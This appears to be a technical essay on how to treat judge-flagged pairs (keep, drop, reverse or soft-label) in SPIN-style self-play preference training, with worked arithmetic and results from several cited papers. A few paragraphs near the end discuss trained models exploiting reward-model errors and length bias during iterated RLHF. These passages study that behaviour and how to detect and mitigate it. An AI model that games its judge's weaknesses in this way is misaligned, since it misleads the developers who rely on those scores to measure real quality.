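| 10% | $t=s=0.8$ | 10% | 2.7% (74% left) | 20% |
| 30% | $t=0.9$, $s=0.6$ | 30% | 6.7% (45% left) | 31% |

After reversal, every label matches the judge's output, so a judge that is wrong one time in five leaves 20% false labels however good the model is. If the demonstration was actually better in 90% of pairs, reversal doubles the share of false labels from 10% to 20%. When $t$ and $s$ are equal, reversal reduces false labels only if the model's true win share exceeds the judge's error rate.

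Dropping leaves the smallest share of false labels in all three cases, and a smaller share than keeping whenever the judge is better than chance. But this share doesn't measure how much correct data is left.

### Correct labels minus false ones

At the first step of a SPIN iteration all pairs have the same weight, so a false label roughly cancels a correct one if the pairs are otherwise alike. That suggests counting correct labels minus false ones. For 1,000 pairs, the three cases come out like this:

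| Case | Keep | Drop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.3$, $t=s=0.8$ | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| $p=0.1$, $t=s=0.8$ | 800 | 700 | 600 |
| $p=0.3$, $t=0.9$, $s=0.6$ | 400 | 390 | 380 |

Dropping is always halfway between keeping and reversing. Pairs judged in favor of the demonstration contribute the same amount under all three treatments. Suppose $A$ of the judged model wins are true and $B$ are false. Keeping their labels contributes $B-A$, dropping the pairs contributes nothing, and reversing the labels contributes $A-B$. Reversing therefore gains only if more than half of the judged model wins are true, which means $pt>(1-p)(1-s)$. If fewer than half are true, keeping every label is best.

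In the third case, just under half of the judged model wins (270 of 550) are true, so the three treatments are nearly equal, even though their shares of false pairs range from 6.7% to 31%.

Having humans check the judged model wins tests this condition directly, without needing $t$ or $s$. If they check 100 wins, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the 49 confirmed wins in the earlier example can't show whether the condition holds, but 70 would be fairly clear evidence.

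For DNPO, with its judged share of about 30%, the answer depends on the judge's unknown error rates. If $t=s=0.8$, only 44% of the reversals were correct, and keeping the labels would have been better. If $t=0.6$ and $s=0.9$, 80% were correct.

The count assumes a fixed set of prompts. If prompts are plentiful and training time is the limit, the developer can replace the dropped pairs. In the first case, a developer who starts with about 1,613 prompts has 1,000 left after filtering, which give a count of 806, compared with 600 for 1,000 reversed pairs. Dropping is therefore favoured when prompts are plentiful, but if they are scarce, the choice is between keeping and reversing, depending on which the human check supports.

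### Dropping often does better than the count predicts

In experiments, dropping often beats both keeping and reversing, although with a fixed set of prompts it can never beat both on the count. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets, training Llama3-8B with DPO each time. Five of their methods for finding suspect labels come in two versions, one that drops the suspect pairs and one that reverses them. For three of these five, the table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's answers.

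| Treatment of suspect pairs | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: drop | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: reverse | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: drop | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: reverse | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
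| All six reward models disagree: drop | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| All six reward models disagree: reverse | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |

Dropping scored higher than reversing in 16 of 20 comparisons across five methods and four datasets. Dropping beat the uncleaned data in 13 comparisons, while reversing beat it in 3. Dropping beat both alternatives in 12.

Part of the explanation may be that Yeh and Li fine-tuned the base model on the chosen answers before DPO. Reversing a pair makes the formerly rejected answer a fine-tuning target, and that answer may be poor even if it is better than the other one. Dropping the pair removes both answers from the fine-tuning data. A SPIN developer wouldn't have this problem, because their model has already finished supervised fine-tuning.

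Individual scores in the table may be unreliable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs that all six reward models reject cuts the score from 6.318 to 3.273. The majority rule drops those same pairs and more, yet it raises the score to 8.478. The labels alone seem unlikely to explain both effects, so the training runs may have been unstable. The pairs also come from ordinary preference datasets, not from comparisons of demonstrations with samples from the model in training. Still, 16 out of 20 is a clear enough pattern to make dropping the cautious default when nobody has checked the judge.

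### What the count leaves out

A false label can do more harm than a correct label does good, because its weight in the gradient can be larger (2.7 times as large in the earlier example). If the harm is twice the good, the values in the first case become 100 for keeping, 440 for dropping and 400 for reversing, so dropping becomes the best option instead of the second best.

**Systematic errors.** False labels that share a cause all push the model the same way, whereas randomly scattered ones mostly weaken the training signal. Suppose the 380 judged model wins in the first case consist of 200 factual answers, with 180 true wins, and 180 stories, with 60 true wins. Since 63% of the judged wins are true, the total supports reversing every pair, which would leave 100 more correct labels than false ones. But 120 of the 140 false wins are stories, so they share a cause. The developer can treat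 the two types of prompt separately, and reversing only the factual pairs while keeping the labels on the stories would leave 220 more correct labels than false ones.

**Lost prompts.** The count puts no value on the 380 prompts that dropping removes in this example.

**Correct labels on weak demonstrations.** In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a model whose answers typically deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Every label is correct, yet the model may get worse if training makes the chosen answers more likely. The example is realistic, as they estimate that about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve. SPIN pairs can have the same fault, and only extra samples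 of the kind fDPO draws can reveal it.

### Does a margin help?

Let $g$ be the model sample's score minus the demonstration's. Requiring $g$ to exceed a margin makes sense if narrow wins are more often mistakes than wide ones.

Morimura and colleagues tested different margins for fDPO with their 160-million-parameter model and the mixed AlpacaFarm data. The filter dropped a pair only if the new answer scored more than $\epsilon$ higher than the chosen answer. Larger values of $\epsilon$ generally made the trained model worse, and the best result came with no margin.

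They also compared the filter's decisions with the gold reward model's scores. Larger margins raised precision (the share of dropped pairs that were poor) but lowered recall (the share of poor pairs that were dropped). The harm from the poor pairs left in the data apparently outweighed the benefit of the good pairs saved. Morimura and colleagues conclude in their main text that a margin isn't necessary, but in their appendix they advise tuning it carefully.

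The count gives a simple reason why zero can be the right margin. Let $w(g)$ be the share of pairs with gap $g$ in which the model sample really is better. Keeping such a pair is worth $1-2w$ on average, and dropping it is worth nothing, so dropping pays as soon as $w$ exceeds one half. If the judge has no lean towards either answer, that happens at a gap of zero. A narrow win is then close to a coin toss, and dropping it costs almost nothing. (The reasoning fits fDPO only loosely, because its new answer isn't part of the pair.)

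If a judge favors model-written text, the model's answer should have to win by some margin before a developer drops or reverses the pair. For example, if the judge scores model-written text two points too high, a two-point gap means the answers are equally good, and the demonstration is probably better in any pair with a smaller gap. The right margin is the score gap at which people rate the two answers as equally good. fDPO had little need for a margin in the AlpacaFarm test because models wrote all the answers, but a developer with human demonstrations can't assume the same.

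Margins also don't transfer well between models. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) used the reference model instead of a judge. They trained only on pairs where its average log-probabilities per token for the two answers differed by more than a threshold, whichever answer it favoured. Mistral 7B scored best on MT-Bench (7.13, against 6.96 with all the data) with a threshold of 0.5, which kept 70% of UltraFeedback. A Llama model scored best (7.80, against 7.40) with a threshold of 2, which kept 31%.

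This measure looks like a poor substitute for a judge on SPIN pairs. The model wrote the sample, so the sample's log-probability per token will nearly always be high, and the difference will mostly depend on how unlikely the demonstration is under the model. Filtering on that difference would favour demonstrations that are unlike the model's own text, whether or not they are good.

### Three zones

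If false labels do more harm than correct ones do good, it makes sense to keep the label when the demonstration is probably better, reverse it when the model sample is clearly better, and drop the pair otherwise. None of the studies described so far has tested this rule on pairs of demonstrations and model samples, but its thresholds can be derived from the same arithmetic.

Let a false label cost $\lambda$ times what a correct one gains. For pairs with gap $g$, keeping the label is worth $(1-w)-\lambda w$, which is positive when

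$$w<\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Reversing it is worth $w-\lambda(1-w)$, which is positive when

$$w>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Between these thresholds, keeping and reversing the label both have negative value, so the developer should drop the pair. With $\lambda=1$, the two thresholds are equal at one half, which is why dropping is never the single best choice on the simple count. With $\lambda=2$, the developer keeps the label if the model sample is better in less than a third of such pairs and reverses it if the share is above two thirds. With $\lambda=2.7$, the ratio of weights in the earlier example, the thresholds are 27% and 73%.

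To turn these shares into score gaps, the developer needs human-checked pairs from the whole range of gaps:

1. Score every pair and divide the range of $g$ into about six bands, including bands where the demonstration leads.
2. Draw 50 pairs at random from each band and have people compare the answers without knowing their source. Count a tie as half a model win.
3. Fit a logistic curve, $w(g)=\sigma(a+bg)$, to the results, giving each pair a weight that reflects its band's real size.
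4. Choose $\lambda$ and read off the two margins,

$$m_{\text{drop}}=\frac{-\log\lambda-a}{b},\qquad m_{\text{reverse}}=\frac{\log\lambda-a}{b}$$

5. Test the margins on checked pairs that played no part in the fit, separately for each main type of prompt.

Suppose the fit gives $a=-1$ and $b=0.5$. People then consider the two answers equally good when the judge scores the model sample two points higher. With $\lambda=2$, the margin for dropping is 0.6 and the margin for reversing is 3.4. The developer keeps the label if the sample trails or leads by less than 0.6 points, drops the pair if it leads by 0.6 to 3.4, and reverses the pair if it leads by more. For a judge without a lean ($a=0$), $m_{\text{drop}}$ would be −1.4, so the developer would also drop pairs in which the demonstration leads by less than 1.4 points.

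The curve matters because, with 50 pairs per band, each band's share has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is too wide to place a threshold one band at a time. If the curve hardly rises, larger gaps from this judge aren't much more reliable than smaller ones. If $w$ never reaches the upper threshold, the developer shouldn't reverse any pairs.

The value of $\lambda$ is harder to find. The ratio of the gradient weights gives a rough starting point, but how much harm the errors actually do depends on whether they share a cause. A developer who can do a few short training runs can compare $\lambda=1$, 2 and 4. One who can't should probably start at 2 or above, because reversal rarely helped in Yeh and Li's experiments.

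A judge that compares answers side by side doesn't give a score gap, but agreement between judges can be used instead. For instance, one could reverse a pair only when several judges prefer the model sample in both presentation orders, and drop it when they split. Yeh and Li's results weakly support this. Reversing scored higher than dropping on two of the four datasets when all six reward models had to disagree with the label, but on none when a majority was enough.

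### How often people agree with a reversal

Liu and colleagues measured how many reversals people would confirm. While building the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2, they used reward models to choose which labels to keep and which to reverse in a large pool of public preference pairs. People then judged random samples from both groups.

| Reward model that made the decision | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
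|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (baseline) | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (baseline) | 72% | 61% |
| Both baselines combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model trained on human-guided labels | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| The last two models combined | 86% | 92% |

The baselines were strong reward models for late 2024, yet people rejected about four in ten of their flips. When people agree with 57% of flips, reversal produces more correct labels than false ones, but it helps overall only if a false label does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good (57 divided by 43). At 92% agreement, that limit rises to 11.5 times.

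Combining the two baselines didn't help, perhaps because they have the same developer and make the same mistakes. The large improvement came with models trained on labels that people had checked or guided. Some of it may be due to the guidelines, if the people who judged the samples followed the same ones as those who labelled the training data. Liu and colleagues also don't report how many pairs people judged. Even so, a rise from 57% to 92% is too large for guidelines or chance to explain most of it.

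They also trained reward models with and without the flipped pairs, at nine stages of data collection. With human-guided labels, adding the flipped pairs raised the average benchmark score at every stage, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. When the best reward model and a group of language models did the selection without human examples, adding the flipped pairs lowered the score at seven of the nine stages, mostly by about half a point. Whether adding flipped pairs helped or hurt therefore depended on the quality of the judge, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

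These experiments trained reward models, not language models, on general preference pairs in which human demonstrations had no special role. A baseline reward model could therefore do better or worse than 57% on SPIN pairs. Still, the figure shows that an off-the-shelf model's preference isn't enough to justify a reversal.

### Soft labels

A developer who has fitted $w(g)$ doesn't have to sort the pairs into zones. A soft label puts the probability itself into the loss. With $\Delta$ as the demonstration's implicit reward minus the model sample's, the loss becomes

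$$-(1-w)\log\sigma(\Delta)-w\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is the ordinary loss for predicting an uncertain outcome, with the kept and reversed labels each weighted by their probability. Its slope in $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-(1-w)$. At the start of an iteration, when $\Delta=0$, the pair has $1-2w$ times the effect of a kept pair, which means the full effect at $w=0$, no effect at $w=0.5$ and the opposite effect at $w=1$.

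In the three worked cases, 63%, 31% and 49% of the judged model wins are true. A soft label would reverse the pairs in the first case at 26% of full strength, keep those in the second at 38%, and practically drop those in the third. With soft labels, no one has to choose between keeping, dropping and reversing, and a small error in $w$ makes only a small difference.

Soft labels also limit how far training widens the reward gap. The slope reaches zero when $\sigma(\Delta)=1-w$, so a pair with $w=0.2$ has no effect when the demonstration's implicit reward is 1.39 points higher than the model answer's. A hard label keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly.

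The method depends on $w$ being a calibrated probability. A reward model's estimate, $\sigma(g)$, may be far too confident, and it includes any bias the model has towards model-written text. If people judge the answers equally good at a gap of two points, the true probability is 0.5 but $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, and the loss would reverse these pairs at about three quarters of full strength.

### Losses that correct for noise

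A noise-corrected loss starts from the opposite idea. It uses hard labels but changes the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Suppose every label is the judge's verdict and is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. With $D$ as the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(D)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-D)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

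If the same pair appeared many times, labeled correctly in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its appearances and incorrectly in the rest, this loss would average out to the DPO loss with the correct label.

But each pair normally appears with just one label. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the corrected loss gives every pair 1.67 times its normal effect at the first step, including the falsely labelled ones. If $\varepsilon$ is the same for all pairs, this is equivalent to a higher learning rate. Later in training, the slope never falls below a third, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, without limit. The correction also assumes that errors are random, so it can't fix a judge's consistent errors on the same kind of story. For a few tens of thousands of pairs and a judge with a known bias, soft labels look safer. According to Diwan and colleagues, modified objectives for noisy preferences have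 seen limited adoption compared with standard DPO.

The main method of Houliston and colleagues has a similar drawback. It multiplies each answer's implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the uncertainty of the answer's score and $\tau$ sets the strength. The inflated rewards make the loss flatten earlier for uncertain pairs, which limits the effect of long training on them. However, the factor also multiplies the gradient. When a SPIN iteration starts, all implicit rewards are zero and the loss has not yet flattened for any pair, so uncertain answers get larger updates. Houliston and colleagues describe one setting where the factor is 1.3 for an answer of average uncertainty, which makes the first steps 30% larger than in plain DPO.

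Comparing groups of answers is another way to reduce the effect of false labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, replace each implicit reward in the DPO loss with an average over several answers. In one experiment they labelled answers by origin, much as SPIN does, with Llama 3 70B writing the chosen answers and Llama 3 8B the rejected ones. With these labels, training on groups of two or three beat training on single pairs. When GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them instead, groups had no clear advantage.

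Training on GPT-4o's labels also produced better models than training on labels based on each answer's origin, but the difference was smaller for larger groups. This supports judging the answers before labelling them, although GPT-4o was the evaluator in these experiments too.

Comparing groups of answers instead of single answers helps only if the chosen source is better on average. Suppose answer quality follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both sources. If a demonstration beats a sample 70% of the time, the average of five demonstrations beats the average of five samples 88% of the time. If the model instead wins 60% of single comparisons, a label that prefers the group of demonstrations is wrong 71% of the time. Most datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, so the developer could average only the model's samples.

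### When the model is already better than the demonstration

Anchored preference optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, sets whether each answer becomes more or less likely, which DPO leaves open. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the version called APO-zero has the loss

$$-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

Minimising it raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. This suits demonstrations that are better than what the model normally writes. APO-down is for a model that is already better than the chosen answers. Its gradient lowers the chosen answer's probability while widening the difference between the two, so the rejected answer falls further. A loss with this gradient is

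$$\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

At the first step, when both implicit rewards are zero, the two terms push the chosen answer equally hard in opposite directions, so only the rejected answer's probability falls. Once it has fallen, the second term weakens and the chosen answer's probability starts to fall too. For the model that deserves 9 out of 10, training first discourages the answer that deserves 6 and then, more gently, the one that deserves 8.

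APO-down doesn't repair a false label. If the model sample is better but is still labeled as rejected, training lowers the better answer's probability first and furthest. The developer therefore has to drop or reverse pairs the model wins before using APO-down. Where the demonstration does beat the sample, the developer can draw a few extra samples to choose between APO-zero and APO-down. APO-zero fits if the demonstration beats most of them, and APO-down fits if it beats only the one in the pair.

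D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four preference datasets with the same 32,000 prompts, and an APO loss gave the best result on each. Their best model improved by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. They credit most of the improvement to the data. In the best dataset, the chosen answer was GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the model's own answer. The two answers in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote its answer from scratch, so more of the difference between them reflected quality.

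The same step could save some of the pairs that a developer would otherwise drop. The developer discards the weak demonstration but keeps its prompt, using the model's winning sample as the rejected answer and an improved version of that sample as the chosen one. This requires a reviser that can improve on the model's best work, and the result is partly distillation from that reviser.

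## When to score, and how often to score again

A margin or soft label fits one version of the model, and every round of training produces another. The developer therefore has to decide when to begin scoring, how often to draw and score new samples, whether a dropped pair can return, and whether to update the judge. DNPO and fDPO make different choices:

| | DNPO | fDPO |
|---|---|---|
| First scoring | Before the second iteration | Before the first epoch |
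| New samples and scores | Once per iteration of three epochs | Every epoch |
| Reconsidering a pair | Each iteration labels it afresh | A dropped pair never returns |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini throughout | A reward model trained once, at the start |

### What goes out of date

Further training doesn't change which of two fixed texts is better, but it can make an old sample less representative of the model's current answers. Suppose the model used to invent statistics and has stopped. A pair whose rejected answer contains invented statistics is still labeled correctly, but it trains against a habit the model no longer has. The model may also have learned to beat that demonstration, which wouldn't be apparent from the old pair. The judge's error rates can become outdated too, because they depend on which model wrote the answers.

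*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared training on new samples with training longer on old ones. Its method is a variant of SPIN with a different loss, explained below. Extra epochs on the first iteration's samples improved Mistral-7B at first, but its score levelled off below the one it reached with two epochs on new samples. The experiment used no judge, so it supports drawing new samples, which then need their own scores.

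Sampling is fairly quick. On eight H100 processors, Wang and colleagues needed 0.83 hours to generate 50,000 answers and 3.20 hours to train for two epochs. Drawing new samples before each epoch instead of each iteration would add about 20% to the total time, plus the time needed for scoring. A judge that scores answers separately needs to score each demonstration only once. But any error in that score affects every later comparison with that demonstration, so it's worth averaging several scores if the judge's output varies.

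### DNPO's warm-up

DNPO's first iteration is plain SPIN. Yang and colleagues say this is because the starting model is not yet aligned with "preference knowledge", and they describe the round as a warm-up in which it can acquire some. This doesn't really explain why they leave out the scoring, because GPT-4o-mini compares the answers and its labels don't depend on what the model in training has learned about preferences.

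Yang and colleagues put the judged win share near 30% in every round. If that also holds for the starting model, the model trained on about as many false labels during the warm-up as it would have in later rounds without relabelling. Waiting to relabel would be better justified if the model rarely won at the start, because with a judge that is right 80% of the time, reversal reduces false labels only once the true win share passes 20%.

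The warm-up raised Zephyr-7B's benchmark average from 0.587 to 0.596. The whole gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose from 0.340 to 0.393, while the changes on the other five benchmarks cancelled out. For Llama-3.2-3B, the other model that Yang and colleagues tested, the average rose only from 0.514 to 0.516. They don't report a run that relabels from the start, so it's unclear whether the warm-up helps DNPO.

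Relabelling helped most in iteration 2 and barely helped in iteration 3, but those single-round runs don't show when a continuous schedule should begin or end. A developer can decide this more directly by auditing a few hundred pairs before the first round and starting to reverse labels once people agree with clearly more than half of the judge's verdicts that the model's answer is better.

### How a dataset shrinks by chance

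fDPO permanently removes a pair after a single loss, so bad luck alone can shrink the dataset. Suppose the model doesn't improve, and a demonstration is better than 70% of what it writes. If the demonstration is compared with one new, independent sample each epoch, its chance of surviving five epochs is $0.7^5$, or 17%.

With 1,000 such pairs, fDPO would train on 700 in the first epoch and 168 in the fifth. Over all five epochs, it would train on 1,941 pairs, counting repeats, compared with 5,000 without the filter. Morimura and colleagues found that the number of remaining pairs also fell roughly exponentially on the mixed AlpacaFarm data. A steady rate of removal is therefore not evidence that the model is steadily surpassing the responses in its data.

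Weak demonstrations lose to the model's answer more often, so the filter removes more of them than random deletion would. Suppose half of the demonstrations lose 10% of the time and the other half lose 50%. The first epoch removes 30% of the pairs. After all five epochs, 31% of the original pairs survive, and 95% of the survivors come from the stronger half. However, the filter also removes 41% of the stronger half.

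### Several samples, readmission, or a single scoring

The developer can make each decision less random by drawing several samples and dropping the pair only if the demonstration loses to most of them. With five samples, a demonstration that loses 30% of single comparisons loses the majority vote 16% of the time, and its chance of surviving five epochs rises from 17% to 41%. With fifteen samples, its chance of surviving rises to 77%. A demonstration that loses 70% of single comparisons loses the five-sample vote 84% of the time, so the filter still removes most weak demonstrations.

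In the SPACE experiments, generating three answers per prompt took 4.50 hours instead of 0.83. If the developer used the extra answers only for scoring and trained on one per prompt, an iteration would take nearly twice as long, not counting the judge's time. Morimura and colleagues tried a faster way to reduce the effect of chance, sampling less randomly during filtering, but it didn't improve the model and sometimes made it worse. They suggest this is because the filter then compares demonstrations with answers unlike those the model writes during training.

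Readmission suits SPIN-style pairs better. Each iteration produces a new sample for every prompt, so a dropped prompt can return with a new rejected answer. In the example where the demonstration has a 30% chance of losing, about 700 of 1,000 prompts enter training each time, and only 0.2% miss all five iterations. Each decision is also based on the sample that would go into the pair.

With reversal, readmission means that the same demonstration can be chosen in one iteration and rejected in the next. Over three iterations, this happens to 63% of the prompts in the example. The average effect is still sensible, because the demonstration is chosen 70% of the time and rejected 30%, so the updates partly cancel and leave about 40% of the full effect. A soft label with $w=0.3$ has the same effect at the start of an iteration.

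Scoring only once, before training begins, also avoids removing more pairs by chance with each new round of scoring. This is reasonable for a short run on a fixed set of pairs. In a longer run, the labels and the filter become increasingly outdated as the model changes.

### Why a fixed judge finds fewer bad pairs

Morimura and colleagues measured fDPO's filter at each epoch. Its precision stayed steady, but its recall, the share of poor pairs it found, kept falling. They attribute this to fixed errors in the reward model, which scores the same chosen answers too high every time.

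In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 pairs have a poor chosen answer. The reward model overrates 60 of these answers so badly that it never drops their pairs. In each epoch, it drops each of the other 240 pairs with a 50% chance, and it also drops 10% of the 700 good pairs.

| Epoch | Recall in that epoch | Poor share of the pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | – | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 22% |
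| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | under 1% | 20% |
| 16 | almost zero | 32% |

The judge has removed most of the poor pairs it can detect, so from then on it mainly removes good ones, even though it is no worse at scoring any particular pair. By epoch 16, the data is slightly worse than before filtering and contains only 190 pairs. (Morimura and colleagues allowed at most 16 epochs for their 160M model, but they don't report this decline.) A developer who removes pairs permanently should stop filtering when human checks find that most newly dropped pairs were good.

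More samples from the model won't solve this problem, because the error is in the demonstration's score. A judge that makes different errors might find some of the bad pairs that are left. The developer can test this by having a second judge score the remaining pairs and asking people to check those on which the judges disagree.

### Updating the judge

A reward model learns from answers written by particular models. As the model in training changes, its answers look less like that data, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether retraining the reward model prevents this. They trained a 410M-parameter Pythia model by reinforcement learning over four rounds. In each round, a 7B gold reward model stood in for human raters and labelled pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions. Smaller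 reward models were trained on these labels, and their scores were used to train the Pythia model.

The reward models became more robust over the rounds, and the trained model's gold score rose. It rose most when each new reward model was trained on the labels from all rounds so far, rather than only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model's errors remained after the fourth. Restarting the language model from its original fine-tuned checkpoint each round was more robust than continuing from later versions, since continued runs often failed to recover from early exploitation.

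Reinforcement learning pushes the model directly towards high scores, so it probably exposes a judge's weaknesses faster than dropping pairs does. Reversing pairs falls between the two, because it trains the model towards answers the judge prefers. Still, a developer who retrains a reward model between SPIN iterations should add human-checked pairs containing the latest samples to its training set and keep the older checked pairs. If relabelling has already taught the model a bad habit, restarting from the original checkpoint with corrected labels may work better than training the habit away.

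A prompted judge needs no retraining, but the developer does need to recheck its error rates. If the developer replaces the judge, the new one should rescore the demonstrations too, since a score of 85 from one judge may not mean the same as 85 from another.

### When self-play stalls for other reasons

SPIN can stop improving even if every label is correct. One suggested cause is that the model's samples become too similar to the demonstrations. If the two answers in a pair are identical, their log ratios cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ regardless of the model's parameters, so training on that pair doesn't change the model. Wang and colleagues' work on triplets and the SPACE paper both attribute SPIN's instability to this loss of signal.

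The argument that updates cancel is exact when the two texts are identical, but weaker when only their distributions match. Two independent draws from the same distribution usually differ, and their updates cancel only on average, so a run with few pairs could drift. Exact matches should be common for short formulas and rare for long chat answers.

The stall that Yang and colleagues observed after the first SPIN iteration is different. The log-probabilities of the model's samples hardly changed between rounds but remained far from those of the demonstrations, so the model had stopped changing before it matched the demonstrations. Near-identical answers within a pair support the first explanation, while samples that barely change between rounds but still differ from the demonstration support the second.

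The method that Wang and colleagues proposed in January 2026, T-SPIN, adds a third answer $y_0$ from the initial model. With $y$ for the demonstration and $y'$ for the current sample, its loss is

$$\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0|x)\big)$$

The first term favours the demonstration over the current sample, and the second favours the current sample over the initial one. If $y$ and $y'$ become identical, the model can still learn from the second term. T-SPIN also leaves out the reference model, so the loss compares the answers' likelihoods directly.

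SPACE, from December 2025, treats each answer separately. Let $r(u)=\log(\pi_\theta(u|x)/\pi_k(u|x))$ be the log ratio of an answer $u$. With one sample per demonstration, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r(y))-\log\sigma(-r(y'))$$

If the answers are identical, this loss is smallest at $r=0$, so training on the pair keeps the answer's probability from changing, whereas SPIN would let it drift.

The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks. The two papers used different sets, so only rows for the same starting model are comparable.

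| Starting model and method | Start | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN without the second term | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

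Both methods kept improving, while SPIN peaked at iteration 2. The second term accounts for 1.68 points of T-SPIN's 2.85-point lead over SPIN in the last iteration. Nearly 90% of T-SPIN's total gain over the starting model comes from two benchmarks, school mathematics and instruction following, so the improvement is less general than the average suggests. Each result also appears to come from a single run.

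### Whether these remedies replace relabelling

Neither SPIN nor SPACE checks whether the demonstration is better than the model's answer. Wang and colleagues prove that SPACE's optimum is the distribution of the demonstrations and that a model that reaches it stays there. This stability is a drawback when the model should surpass its demonstrations, because it holds the model at their level. In their experiments, SPACE also raised the implicit reward of the demonstrations, while SPIN lowered it. That helps when the demonstration is good, but when a demonstration is wrongly labeled as the better answer, the model learns the wrong answer more effectively.

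T-SPIN offers slight protection, since its second term raises the probability of the current sample. With $\beta=0.1$, though, this push is usually much weaker than the first term's opposite push. The second term can also add false labels, because the initial model's answer will sometimes be the better one.

T-SPIN and SPACE may still reduce the apparent benefit of relabelling. The fixed-noise results suggest that relabelling may have helped DNPO partly by disturbing a stalled run. If so, it should add less to a method that doesn't stall. None of the three papers tests relabelling on top of either method, so a developer can't tell how much of the benefit would remain.

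Mixing in data from earlier rounds is another way to steady the training. Alami and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that standard SPIN already takes its rejected answers from the two previous models in equal shares, but uses only the latest one as the reference. Their method, α-SPIN, replaces that reference with

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{previous}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$$

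which keeps the model closer to where it started. They found that this helped on at least some tasks. They also report promising results for fictitious play, in which the model trains against a mixture of its earlier versions, from the third iteration on.

Yang and colleagues got a much worse result for α-SPIN. On Zephyr-7B, it averaged 0.574, below both DNPO's 0.604 and the starting model's 0.587. But they describe α-SPIN as mixing data equally from the last two models, which Alami and colleagues say is what standard SPIN does. The comparison may therefore not have tested the new reference model.

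A developer who relabels can reuse earlier pairs without scoring them again if the judge and the margins are the same. New and old pairs need separate records, because combining them would hide a recent change in the model's win share.

### What to record in each round

The developer should measure the judged win share on a random sample of all the original prompts, broken down by type, because the prompts that survive a filter are no longer typical. A rising share can mean that the model has improved or that the judge has become easier to mislead. Suppose the true win share stays at 30% and the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.9, but its specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The judged share then rises from 41% to 48% even though the model hasn't improved. The developer should also record average scores, because they can change when the win share doesn't. In the DNPO experiments, GPT-4o-mini's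 average score for plain SPIN's answers fell from about 83 to 79 while the win share stayed near 30%.

The developer should count the remaining pairs separately for each type of prompt. If pairs are permanently removed, it helps to compare these counts with the number that would remain by chance alone, based on the rate at which pairs were removed in the first epoch. If pairs are reversed instead, none disappear, so the useful count is the number of labels that changed since the last round. Frequent changes suggest that many comparisons are close.

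Wolf and colleagues cite a bias towards long answers as a common form of reward-model exploitation. If the model's answers grow longer as its judged win share rises, people should compare some pairs of similar length. If the model's advantage disappears in those pairs, the judge was probably rewarding length. Comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers before training gives an earlier warning, because it shows whether the next round will teach the model to write longer answers.

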